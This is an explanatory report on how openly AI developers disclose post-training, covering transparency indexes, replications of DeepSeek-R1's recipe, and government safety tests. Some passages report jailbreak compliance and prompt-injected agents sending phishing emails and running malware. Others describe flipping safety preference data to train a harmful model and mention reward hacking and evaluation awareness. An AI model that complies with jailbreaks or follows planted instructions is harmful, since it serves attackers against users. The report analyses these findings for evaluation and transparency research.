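In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. But OpenAI's service rejected 44.8% of the test prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini, so the test compared R1 with o3-mini plus a filter. The result is useful for choosing between the two products, but it is weaker evidence of which developer trained its model better.

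The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

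NIST has a political stake in the comparison, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". The announcement also doesn't specify whether the US companies' filters were active during the jailbreak test. Still, a gap of 94% to 8% is large, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an independent study from April 2025, also found that R1 responded harmfully to many unsafe prompts. It found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, which agrees with DeepSeek's own later figures of 25.2% and 17.6%.

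The most prominent government test of Kimi K3 measured its capabilities. CAISI, which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute published the results in July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The assessment includes ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

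The Decoder also reports that K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the closed US models to measure their full ability, so the scores can't be used to compare how readily the models refuse. The test also doesn't show whether Moonshot tried and failed to train K3 to refuse cyberattacks, or never tried.

### The case for withholding safety data

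Developers have a better reason to withhold safety data than most other post-training data. Adversarial prompts can be used as attacks, and gaps in a collection of them could show an attacker where the model has had little training. Preference data can be more dangerous to release, because each rejected response may be a full answer to a dangerous question. An attacker could also swap the preferred and rejected responses and train a harmful model on the data. For a similar reason, Wallace and colleagues gave only a high-level description of their worst-case test.

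The argument for keeping safety data secret is weaker for open weights than for closed models. OpenAI's test showed that capable attackers can remove gpt-oss's refusals by fine-tuning, so they have little need to search the safety data for gaps. Secrecy still helps against less skilled attackers, who might copy a jailbreak but couldn't retrain a model. It also protects closed models trained on the same data, which may matter to OpenAI and Google.

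When developers don't disclose their safety training in full, outsiders can't tell which training caused which behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes R1's harmful responses as unsurprising, on the grounds that the model had not undergone extensive safety training. Five months later, DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts. R1 may have become less safe than V3 because reasoning training weakened its refusals, because DeepSeek used the safety reward only in the last 400 steps, or because the safety labels were poor. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Outsiders could test such explanations for Olmo 3, because Ai2 released its preference data, including the safety prompts.

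Developers could answer many of these questions without publishing any dangerous text. Meta could release its borderline prompts, which are harmless by definition, and the share of safety data it used for each model size. DeepSeek could add safety scores to its table of R1's results after each training stage. None of the table's 21 tests measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

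## How outside assessors score the disclosures

The most detailed published rating of developers' disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Post-training accounts for only a small part of the score.

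### How the Transparency Index works

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour, computing and methods behind a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

The team asked 23 companies to each submit a report on their own practices. Seven did, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. For six others, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the team compiled the reports itself from public documents. Two team members then independently scored each of the 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

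Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The draft scores averaged about 31 points, and two people who each awarded points at random to 31% of the items would agree on

$$0.31^2 + 0.69^2 \approx 57\%$$

of them. The scorers therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between chance and perfect agreement:

$$\frac{0.894 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx 0.75$$

This is good agreement, but the 138 disagreements average more than ten per company, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

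The team then sent every company its draft scores, and companies could correct them or disclose more. This raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into answering the team.

### Open weights and low scores

The 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, for an average of 30. (The paper also gives this average as 25.3, which doesn't match the final scores.)

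The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, have far more widely known open models but averaged less than the closed developers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, warns against assuming that a company that releases weights is also open about its practices.

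About 14 of the 100 indicators directly concern post-training. Five cover its data: the sources of human-generated data, the instructions given to the people who produce it, their pay and conditions, the sources of synthetic data, and the purpose of synthetic data. The others cover the training stages, the objective of each stage, the training code, the models from which the developer derived its own, the capabilities it optimized for in post-training, and four aspects of safety mitigations. No indicator specifically covers reward models, learning rates or the choice of the final checkpoint, so a company could earn all 14 points and still leave out much of what another team would need to reproduce its post-training.

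| Indicator | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek (R1) | Alibaba (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data acquisition, including human and synthetic data (12 points) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Instructions for human-generated data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stages of training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Objective of each stage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models from which this one derives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Capabilities optimized for in post-training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
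| List of post-training mitigations | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of those mitigations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score out of 100 | 31 | 32 | 26 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba earned both of their data-acquisition points for synthetic data, since each names the models that generated it and explains why. Neither earned a point for human-generated data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* acknowledges that human annotators checked some of the solutions for Qwen3's cold start, but withholds the point because Alibaba doesn't say whether this was the only human annotation or how the annotators were connected to the company. The zeros for instructions are deserved, since none of the three companies has published the full instructions it gave its annotators.

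IBM was the only company to earn the point for training code. The point doesn't guarantee an open recipe, because the indicator accepts code that differs from what the company used internally. IBM also gave a rare figure for the cost of post-training, estimating that it spent \$10 million on its 8-billion-parameter Granite model, including \$2 million for post-training and related experiments.

### What a point can hide

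By this count, DeepSeek earned 7 of the 14 post-training points and Alibaba earned 6. Their reports differ much more than these scores suggest. The R1 paper gives most of DeepSeek's settings and dataset sizes, while the Qwen3 report gives few of Alibaba's. The scores are close because detail beyond the threshold for a point earns nothing.

For some other indicators that appear to cover post-training, the score depends in practice on what the developer discloses about pretraining. Alibaba earned the point for data size by reporting 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text, although it gives no totals for Qwen3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek earned the same point, and the scorers included its roughly 800,000 SFT examples, which they estimated at 4 billion tokens. That is less than 0.03% of its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. Leaving out the SFT data would not have changed DeepSeek's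 answer, because the indicator requires only one significant figure.

DeepSeek got no point for the mix of subjects in its data, even though its R1 paper gives exact counts for mathematics, code and other domains. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* explains that the company described the domains for post-training but not for pretraining. This rule is reasonable for an index of whole models, but it understates what DeepSeek disclosed about post-training.

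A company can also lose a point for publishing late. DeepSeek published its long safety evaluation of R1 eight months after the model, and it is not among the four companies credited with evaluating risks and publishing the results at release. Users needed those results in January, when the model came out, but DeepSeek gets no more credit here for its detailed tests than companies that published nothing.

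The point for stages requires "a clear and complete description", which leaves much to judgement. Alibaba earned it for three stages of pretraining and two of post-training, but Alibaba presents those two, thinking control and distillation, as the goals of its post-training. Its largest models went through four post-training stages, which Stanford CRFM lists correctly under another indicator. The point is probably deserved, but the reason given for it is wrong, so two scorers could agree on a mark even if both misread the document. Meta received no point for stages, although its launch post for Llama 4 lists three.

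### Companies and models without a score

The index covers one flagship model per company. It scored Google on Gemini 2.5, OpenAI on o3 and Mistral on Medium 3, all closed models. Gemma, gpt-oss and Magistral therefore have no score, and their developers' scores are a poor substitute. For example, Mistral received none of the 34 points for data, computing and methods, but in the same year it published the reward formula and filtering procedure for Magistral. It built Magistral Medium by training Medium 3 further.

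OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how it built o3. This result is more relevant to gpt-oss, since OpenAI says it used similar methods to train both models.

The team also excluded non-profit developers, reasoning that their practices naturally differ from companies' practices, so Ai2's Olmo models, the best example of an open post-training recipe, have no score either.

Other gaps arose because companies declined to submit reports. The share of contacted companies that submitted one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5, did not respond, and NVIDIA, Microsoft, Apple and several others refused. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for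 companies that sell to businesses. The third argument is weak because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

The companies' scores are harder to compare because some companies wrote their own reports and the team compiled the rest. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high. They could disclose facts that no outsider would have found, and for 59% of the indicators on how a company built its model, only they earned a point. They may also be more open, since they still led by 4.6 points to 3.5 on six indicators that depend on public material, such as released weights or code.

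DeepSeek scored one point higher than Meta. Meta wrote its own report and DeepSeek did not, so the gap probably understates how much more DeepSeek had already made public. DeepSeek also scored six points higher than Alibaba, but DeepSeek responded to its draft scores and Alibaba apparently did not. Responding raised scores by more than six points on average, so it could account for the whole lead.

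The team could also have missed public information. To check, it had an AI agent search for information about the same six companies, and the agent found relevant material the team had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. But at most one of those indicators per company concerned how the company built its model, so the missed material is unlikely to have lowered the post-training scores much.

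### The fall since 2024

The earlier score of 58 and the 2025 score of 41 are not directly comparable because most of the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only 9 were unchanged. The team also made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list those it optimized for in post-training.

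The set of companies scored also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were added in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. The nine companies scored in both years lost 5 or 6 points on average, roughly a third of the fall in the overall average. This smaller drop still reflects both stricter indicators and real changes in disclosure.

Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Some of the points it lost concern post-training, including those for annotator instructions and for training stages and objectives. However, the 2024 edition came out in May, two months before Meta's long Llama 3 report, and scored Meta on its disclosures about Llama 2. The index correctly shows that Meta became less open, but it skipped Llama 3, the model on which Meta disclosed most.

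Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because its flagship changed from an open model, Mistral 7B, to a closed one.

Wan and colleagues published the 2025 results in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Stanford CRFM still presented them as the latest in July of that year, so the index has no newer edition to settle these questions and no scores for Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3.

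### Ratings of individual models

The European Open Source AI Index covers individual models, so it can include several from one company as well as models from non-profits. Its 14 criteria include separate ones for the data behind the base model and the data behind the version people use. The second is in effect a criterion for post-training data, and the Transparency Index has no such criterion. To meet it, a developer has to document the data sources comprehensively and make them available.

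The August 2026 version has 123 entries. The list has no stated order, but it appears to run from most to least open, since it begins with models whose developers released data and code and has xAI's Grok 2 near the end. Many neighbouring entries are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that they are tied, so a difference of a few places may not reflect a difference in openness.

| Entry in the European index | Place in the list | Score in the Transparency Index |
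|---|---|---|
| Olmo (Ai2) | 4 | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 61 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66 | 32 |
| Granite (IBM) | 71 | 95 |
| Gemma (Google) | 83 | None |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 86 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 89 | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96 | None |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 118 | 26 |

If that reading of the list is right, the two indexes rank R1, Llama 4 and Qwen in the same order but differ sharply on Granite. One reason may be that the European index lists a later version, Granite 4.0. Another is that 36 of the Transparency Index's points cover areas such as usage policies and monitoring, which have no equivalent among the European criteria. IBM earned 33 of those points, but it also earned all 34 for data, computing and methods, so the extra areas can't fully explain the gap. The two projects must also differ in what they accept as disclosure. A company can earn the Transparency Index's point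 for data access by letting a single outside organization, such as an auditor, see the data, whereas the European criteria require sources that are "made available".

The European list is not a reliable guide to post-training disclosure either. Llama 3.1 ranks slightly below Llama 4, and R1 slightly below gpt-oss, although the developers published much fuller accounts of post-training for Llama 3.1 and R1.

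The index's December 2025 entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss cites the model card under three criteria: hardware, preprint and model card. The fields for training data and training code are blank. Under "base model weights", the entry links to the same files as for the final model, although OpenAI never released the base weights. The index's rules allow this when the distinction between base and final model doesn't apply, but it does apply to gpt-oss, so the entry obscures one of OpenAI's main omissions.

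The Model Openness Framework, by White and colleagues, instead sorts models into three classes and requires a complete set of components for each, so a developer can't make up for missing code with good documentation. The lowest class requires a technical report, the middle one adds training code, and the highest adds the datasets and intermediate checkpoints. Llama 4 has no technical report, so it would not reach even the lowest class. R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss could reach the lowest at best, since none of their developers released the training code. Olmo 3 comes closest to the highest class.

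For these models, the framework captures the practical difference between releasing weights and releasing a training recipe better than either index does. But it would put R1 and gpt-oss in the same class, even though the R1 paper would leave another team with far less to guess. All three projects find that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba fall well short of full disclosure, but none measures how closely another team could follow the published post-training methods.

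## Attempts to repeat the published recipes

A report that discloses enough should let another team get close to the developer's result. The best test of this so far came in early 2025, when several teams tried to reproduce DeepSeek's R1. They had only the January preprint, which lacked most of the settings that DeepSeek later added during peer review.

Few teams could afford to train a model with R1's 671 billion parameters. But DeepSeek had also applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model that anyone can download, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. Outsiders could start from the same weights and try to match that score.

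### From 30 to 50 with DAPO

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried this first with plain GRPO and reached only 30, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DAPO*. Other teams had run into similar trouble, and Yu and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek might have left critical details out of its paper. They then made four changes to GRPO. One of these, the treatment of very long responses, has two parts, so their results come in five steps:

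| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| + Higher upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| + Gradual penalty for length | 41 | 3 |
| + Equal weight for every token | 42 | 1 |
| + Replacing groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |

The model could write at most 20,480 tokens. In the plain version, a response that reached this limit counted as wrong, even if its reasoning had been sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues first left such responses out of training, then added a penalty that grows as a response of $n$ tokens approaches the limit:

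$$R_{\text{length}} = -\frac{n - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} \qquad \text{for } 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480$$

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but a length penalty reduces the reward for a right answer of 18,432 tokens to 0.5. Mistral made most of the same changes for Magistral, with a smaller length penalty.

The largest gain came last. The all-right groups that GRPO can't learn from become more common as a model improves. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will be right with probability

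$$0.95^{16} \approx 44\%$$

Yu and colleagues kept generating responses until they had a full batch of mixed groups. Each step required more responses, but the model needed fewer steps, so total training time hardly changed.

The table is better evidence for the combined effect of the changes than for the effect of each one. Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, so the individual gains might differ in another order. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at 30 problems, or 960 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Chance could therefore explain the gains of 1 and 2 points, but not the total gain of 20.

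DeepSeek's refereed paper later partly confirmed the suspicion that details were missing, because it added the clipping limit that the company considered crucial for R1. But Yu and colleagues also had to assemble their own training problems, which may have caused some of the original gap.

They released about 17,000 problems, each with a whole-number answer so that a simple program could check it reliably. For example, when the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, a language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and ask for $k + m + n$, which is 19. Similarly, the train question could ask for the journey time in minutes, so that only "215" would count.

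### Open-Reasoner-Zero's different route

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the same Qwen base model and reached 48.1 with a different algorithm, PPO. It kept the usual clipping limit of 0.2 but dropped the KL penalty and R1-Zero's format reward. The only reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The base model still soon learned the required format, because the program that scored answers could not find them without it.

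The advantage in PPO depends on the critic, the second model that predicts the final reward. For the token at position $t$, it combines the critic's errors at that position and all later ones:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction at position $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward there, which is 0 until the response ends. Hu and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel out, leaving

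$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the final reward. This is close to what GRPO does, except that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward instead of the critic's prediction.

Training was less stable with $\lambda = 0.95$. At that value, the final reward reaches a token 100 positions before the end with a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. In a response of thousands of tokens, training on nearly all of the reasoning would rely on the critic's estimates instead of the final reward. A team that knew only that a developer had used PPO could easily choose this common setting and conclude that PPO didn't work.

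Hu and colleagues built their own dataset of about 129,000 problems from public collections and generated puzzles. After 1,100 training steps, they selected about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps.

Open-Reasoner-Zero reports that its model beat DeepSeek's Qwen-based model with a tenth of the training steps. The leads are small, at 1.1 points on AIME 2024, or about a third of one problem, and 0.5 and 0.6 points on two other tests. Each training step also used 8,192 responses, for about 9.8 million in total. If DeepSeek's Qwen run used 512 responses per step, as R1-Zero did, ten times as many steps would have produced only about 6.1 million.

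Two teams filled the gaps in DeepSeek's preprint with different algorithms and different problems, and both got about the same score as DeepSeek. This is good evidence for the preprint's central idea that a base model can learn to reason from rewards for right answers alone. We can't infer from it which settings DeepSeek used, because more than one set works. Both teams tested only R1-Zero's method, on mathematics and similar problems, and not the four stages that produced R1.

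### Open R1 and the missing responses

Hugging Face planned to repeat the whole R1 pipeline. The project's main page, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, lists three steps: distilling R1's abilities into small models, repeating R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and training a model through all the stages. It marks only the first as complete, in May 2025. When the project was about a year old, nobody had updated its code for seven months, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Open R1*, a page of repository statistics.

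Hugging Face had to generate its own data for distillation, which should have been the easiest part to repeat. DeepSeek had fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on R1's responses but hadn't released those responses. Hugging Face's progress update *Open R1* (2025) reports that R1 wrote two solutions to each of 400,000 mathematics problems, running on 512 H100 processors. A checking program found at least one right answer for 55% of the problems. Llama 3.3, acting as a judge, then recovered another 28,000 problems that the program had wrongly rejected, often because of an unusual answer format.

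The resulting dataset covers 220,000 problems, but a model trained on 94,000 of them did better than one trained on all of them, probably because the additional problems were simpler. Hugging Face couldn't have learned this from DeepSeek's paper, because DeepSeek used different problems. Hugging Face also tried using a reward model to choose among several correct solutions, and found it no better than choosing at random.

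The first 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 43.3 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Both scored 40 on AIME 2025. In May, Hugging Face published a new model trained on 350,000 solutions in mathematics, code and science. It scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's on three of four tests, including AIME 2024 (52.7 against 51.3), but 4.5 points lower on MATH-500.

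DeepSeek's own model scored 43.3 in the earlier comparison and 51.3 in the later one, although its weights had not changed. DeepSeek had reported 55.5. The R1 paper says that DeepSeek sampled between 4 and 64 responses per question but doesn't say how many it used for each test. Hugging Face thinks this explains most of the small differences between its scores and DeepSeek's. The largest model in the series scored 63.0 in Hugging Face's test and 70.0 in DeepSeek's. A team that compared its own result with the published number could therefore conclude that its training had failed when only the test was different.

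Hugging Face's model card, *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, calls the May model "fully open and reproducible". This is true of the last step, since the data, code and training logs are public. But the solutions in the training data still came from R1, so the project made an open copy of R1's abilities without reproducing how R1 acquired them.

### Tülu 3 and Meta's own assistants

Researchers can also compare an open recipe with a withheld one if both start from the same base model. In November 2024, Ai2 released Tülu 3, a set of models post-trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with public data and code, so the results can be compared with those of Meta's own post-trained versions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ai2's models scored higher overall than Meta's. Ai2 later repeated the work with the 405-billion-parameter model, and the model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*,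 links to the training code.

Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The team's blog post, also called *Tülu 3*, says the last stage at first covered only mathematics and precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. The post also reports that this stage improved the average score, whereas earlier kinds of reinforcement learning had tended to improve one test at the expense of others.

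The comparison holds the base model constant, which most replications don't, so any difference between the two assistants must come from post-training or from how Ai2 tested them. But Ai2 didn't attempt to follow Meta's recipe. It had none of Meta's preference data, and it used a verifiable-reward stage that Meta hadn't. Tülu 3 is therefore good evidence that outsiders could match Meta's post-training on the abilities Ai2 tested, but it provides little evidence about whether Meta's chapter contains enough detail to repeat it. Ai2 also chose the tests and knew what it wanted to improve, while Meta was building a commercial assistant.

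Ai2 then applied the recipe to its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 2, describes an adapted version that favours permissively licensed data and extends the reinforcement-learning stage. The resulting assistants were competitive with other open-weight models of similar size, so the method transfers to a second base model, at least when the organization that invented it applies it.

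Nobody can run the same comparison on Qwen3 32B, because Alibaba did not release its base model, as Ettinger and colleagues point out.

### Three versions of one GLM model

Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, offers a newer comparison of the same kind. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, started from the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Zhipu's own post-trained model comes from this base, and so does INTELLECT-3, from the company Prime Intellect. Amazon tested all three with the same software:

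| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 22.7 | 12.3 | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |

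The differences are smallest in mathematics and largest in instruction following, to which Amazon devoted a whole stage of reinforcement learning. Zhipu had released its model over a year earlier, so Amazon could use public data that did not exist when Zhipu did its post-training. The table is better evidence of how much public materials had improved by 2026 than of any weakness in Zhipu's methods.

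Amazon's pipeline has eight stages. SFT comes first, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then for three kinds of agent, and finally for human-style preferences. Chang and colleagues put stages with reliable rewards early and stages with exploitable rewards late, so that reward hacking has less time to do damage. The exception is instruction following, which runs early even though a language model judges the responses. They saw no serious reward hacking there, and think this is because the model already followed instructions fairly well.

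The team measured each stage against the checkpoint before it. Training on instructions raised the score on Multi-Challenge, a test of longer conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised GPQA, a science test, from 68.2 to 73.5, but AIME 2025 fell from 90.8 to 88.0. The coding-agent stage gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the finished model did not keep that gain. These last two changes are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that supervised fine-tuning on public data had already taught the model most of its mathematics. The report acknowledges that some of the team's other conclusions rest on training experience rather than ablations.

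The SFT data contain 9 million examples, all from 17 public datasets. Amazon wrote no new responses and hired no annotators, so another team can download the same files. Many of the responses came from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3, Kimi K2 or gpt-oss. Like Ai2's recipe for Olmo 3 Think, this open recipe therefore depends on models whose developers withheld at least part of their own recipes.

Amazon also searched the datasets for test questions and confirmed 68 matches between training examples and mathematics or science problems from its benchmarks, mostly from AIME 2024. A model trained on those questions can score well even if the replication is poor, so replicators who use AIME 2024 should check their data first.

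Chang and colleagues ran SFT on 512 H200 GPUs and the reinforcement-learning stages on 64 to 256. They consider this compute small enough for teams outside the leading laboratories, but it would still rule out most universities.

The report also includes test results for Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, that don't come from NVIDIA itself. Nemotron scored 89.1 on AIME 2025 and 68.6 on IFBench, and did better than Rufus-Air on two of three customer-service tests. The two models have different base models, so these scores can't be used to compare their post-training recipes.

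### Olmo 3.1, Snowball and Beam

Even a complete recipe can take a lot of computing to repeat. Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors, according to Ettinger and colleagues. That is about 113,000 processor-hours, compared with 147,000 for all of R1's training after V3. Outsiders have so far repeated single stages of Ai2's recipes, as *WildTrace* did with DPO.

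Marin, an open project, released its Snowball model on 29 October 2026. Snowball has 67 billion parameters but uses about 2 billion for each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) gives the project's own estimate that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The paper puts it at about the level of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released almost fifteen months earlier. Snowball's average rank across Marin's tests was 8.13 and gpt-oss's was 8.93, where lower is better, but the gap would need to be about 4.1 to be statistically significant.

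Marin also had to pretrain its own base model and build much of its training software. Either could explain part of this delay, so its length does not directly measure the value of the withheld recipes.

Marin post-trained more than 100 versions of Snowball. The released model descends from a network of 14 of them, connected by SFT, reinforcement learning, a form of preference training, and weight merging, so its history is harder to describe than a list of stages. Most versions got worse on at least some tests. Marin publishes the data, code and decisions behind each version, and promised a full technical report for November. A conventional report might have described only the steps that led to the final model, leaving another team to repeat the failed experiments.

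The word "recipe" can also refer to something much more limited than the procedure that produced a model. Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, on 16 October 2026, and SiliconANGLE's headline said it had open-sourced the "post-training recipes". The article, Deutscher (2026), *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, explains that these are code templates for fine-tuning the finished model. A company could use them to make Beam better at programming, for example.

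### What checkpoints from each stage reveal

Open recipes help researchers even if nobody repeats the full training. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists seven Ai2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that have downloadable weights from after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. Researchers can test each checkpoint to find out at which stage a behaviour appeared.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used such checkpoints to study whether language models can tell human writing from AI writing. He gave German texts to six base models and their post-trained versions, and measured how well their answers separated the two kinds of text:

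$$d' = z(\text{AI texts called AI}) - z(\text{human texts called AI})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that labels 69% of the AI texts and 31% of the human texts "AI" has a $d'$ of about 1. A model that guesses has a $d'$ of 0, even if it gives one answer much more often than the other.

Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average, roughly equivalent to the hit rate falling from 69% to 63% while the false-alarm rate rises from 31% to 37%. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could still separate the texts well, so the models apparently still had the information but did not use it properly in their answers.

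For two of the models, Laubrock had a checkpoint after each post-training stage, and in both the loss occurred during SFT, before any preference training. By combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of the next, he traced the change to the early layers. With only the base and final models, he could not have told which stage caused the loss. Two models are too few to show that SFT usually has this effect, but a developer who wanted to fix the problem in these two would know to look at the SFT data first.

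SFT data can change how a model judges whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. Adding the labelled texts improved the models' answers on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages the models then tended to mistake human messages for AI ones and vice versa.

Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues, who used this method to look for a model's internal representation of whether someone is evaluating it, a question that matters for safety testing. They found the representation already in the base model, and SFT made it stronger.

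### Why failed replications are hard to interpret

A team that follows a report and falls short can't conclude that the report left something out. Its base model may simply be a worse starting point. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained several models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for the exact words. Qwen2-7B already produced it about 3.5% of the time and learned the task after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B produced it about 0.5% of the time and never learned. In a group of 16 responses, the chance of at least one success would be

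$$1 - 0.965^{16} \approx 43\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.995^{16} \approx 8\%$$

respectively. The method and the reward were the same, and only one model had enough early successes to learn from. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for getting closer to the quotation, reinforcement learning could teach even behaviour that the base model almost never showed. A strong base model can cause the opposite mistake, since some Qwen models improve at mathematics even under random rewards, so a successful replication on Qwen may owe less to the recipe than it seems.

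Too little compute is another possible cause of failed replications. A team that stopped training Qwen2-7B after 30 steps would have recorded a failure. Ai2 found large gains in Olmo 3.1 just by training for longer.

Teams also differ in skill and software. Hugging Face generated 15 to 25 solutions per hour on each processor, so its 800,000 solutions would have taken between 32,000 and 53,000 processor-hours. DeepSeek reports 5,000 processor-hours for creating R1's SFT data, which is about the same size. The two figures may not cover the same work, but a gap this large probably reflects DeepSeek's experience in running its own model efficiently. A team with less experience gets fewer attempts from the same budget. *DAPO* also warns that small differences in data or settings can grow into large ones during reinforcement learning.

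A failed reproduction is most informative about a report when someone later finds what was missing. The score of 30 in *DAPO* could have had many causes on its own. Yu and colleagues then raised it to 50 from the same base model, with changes that would have fit on a single page. This made the lower score much stronger evidence that DeepSeek's preprint had left out important details.

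## What the released weights show about undisclosed training

A successful replication shows that a recipe works, but not that the developer used it. Researchers can examine the released weights for evidence of what the developer did. Anyone who downloads a model can give it any input, measure the probability it assigns to any text, and compare it with earlier versions.

### Recovering post-training data

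Developers use special tokens to mark where each turn of a conversation begins, and these tokens usually appear only in post-training. Someone who runs an open model controls its whole input, including these tokens. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the tokens to make models generate text that resembles their own post-training examples. To check the results, they used Ai2's OLMo 2, because its SFT dataset of 939,000 examples is public.

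The number of examples they recovered depends heavily on what counts as a match. The usual method compares characters. If $\text{Lev}(a,b)$ is the number of single-character edits that turn text $a$ into text $b$, their similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

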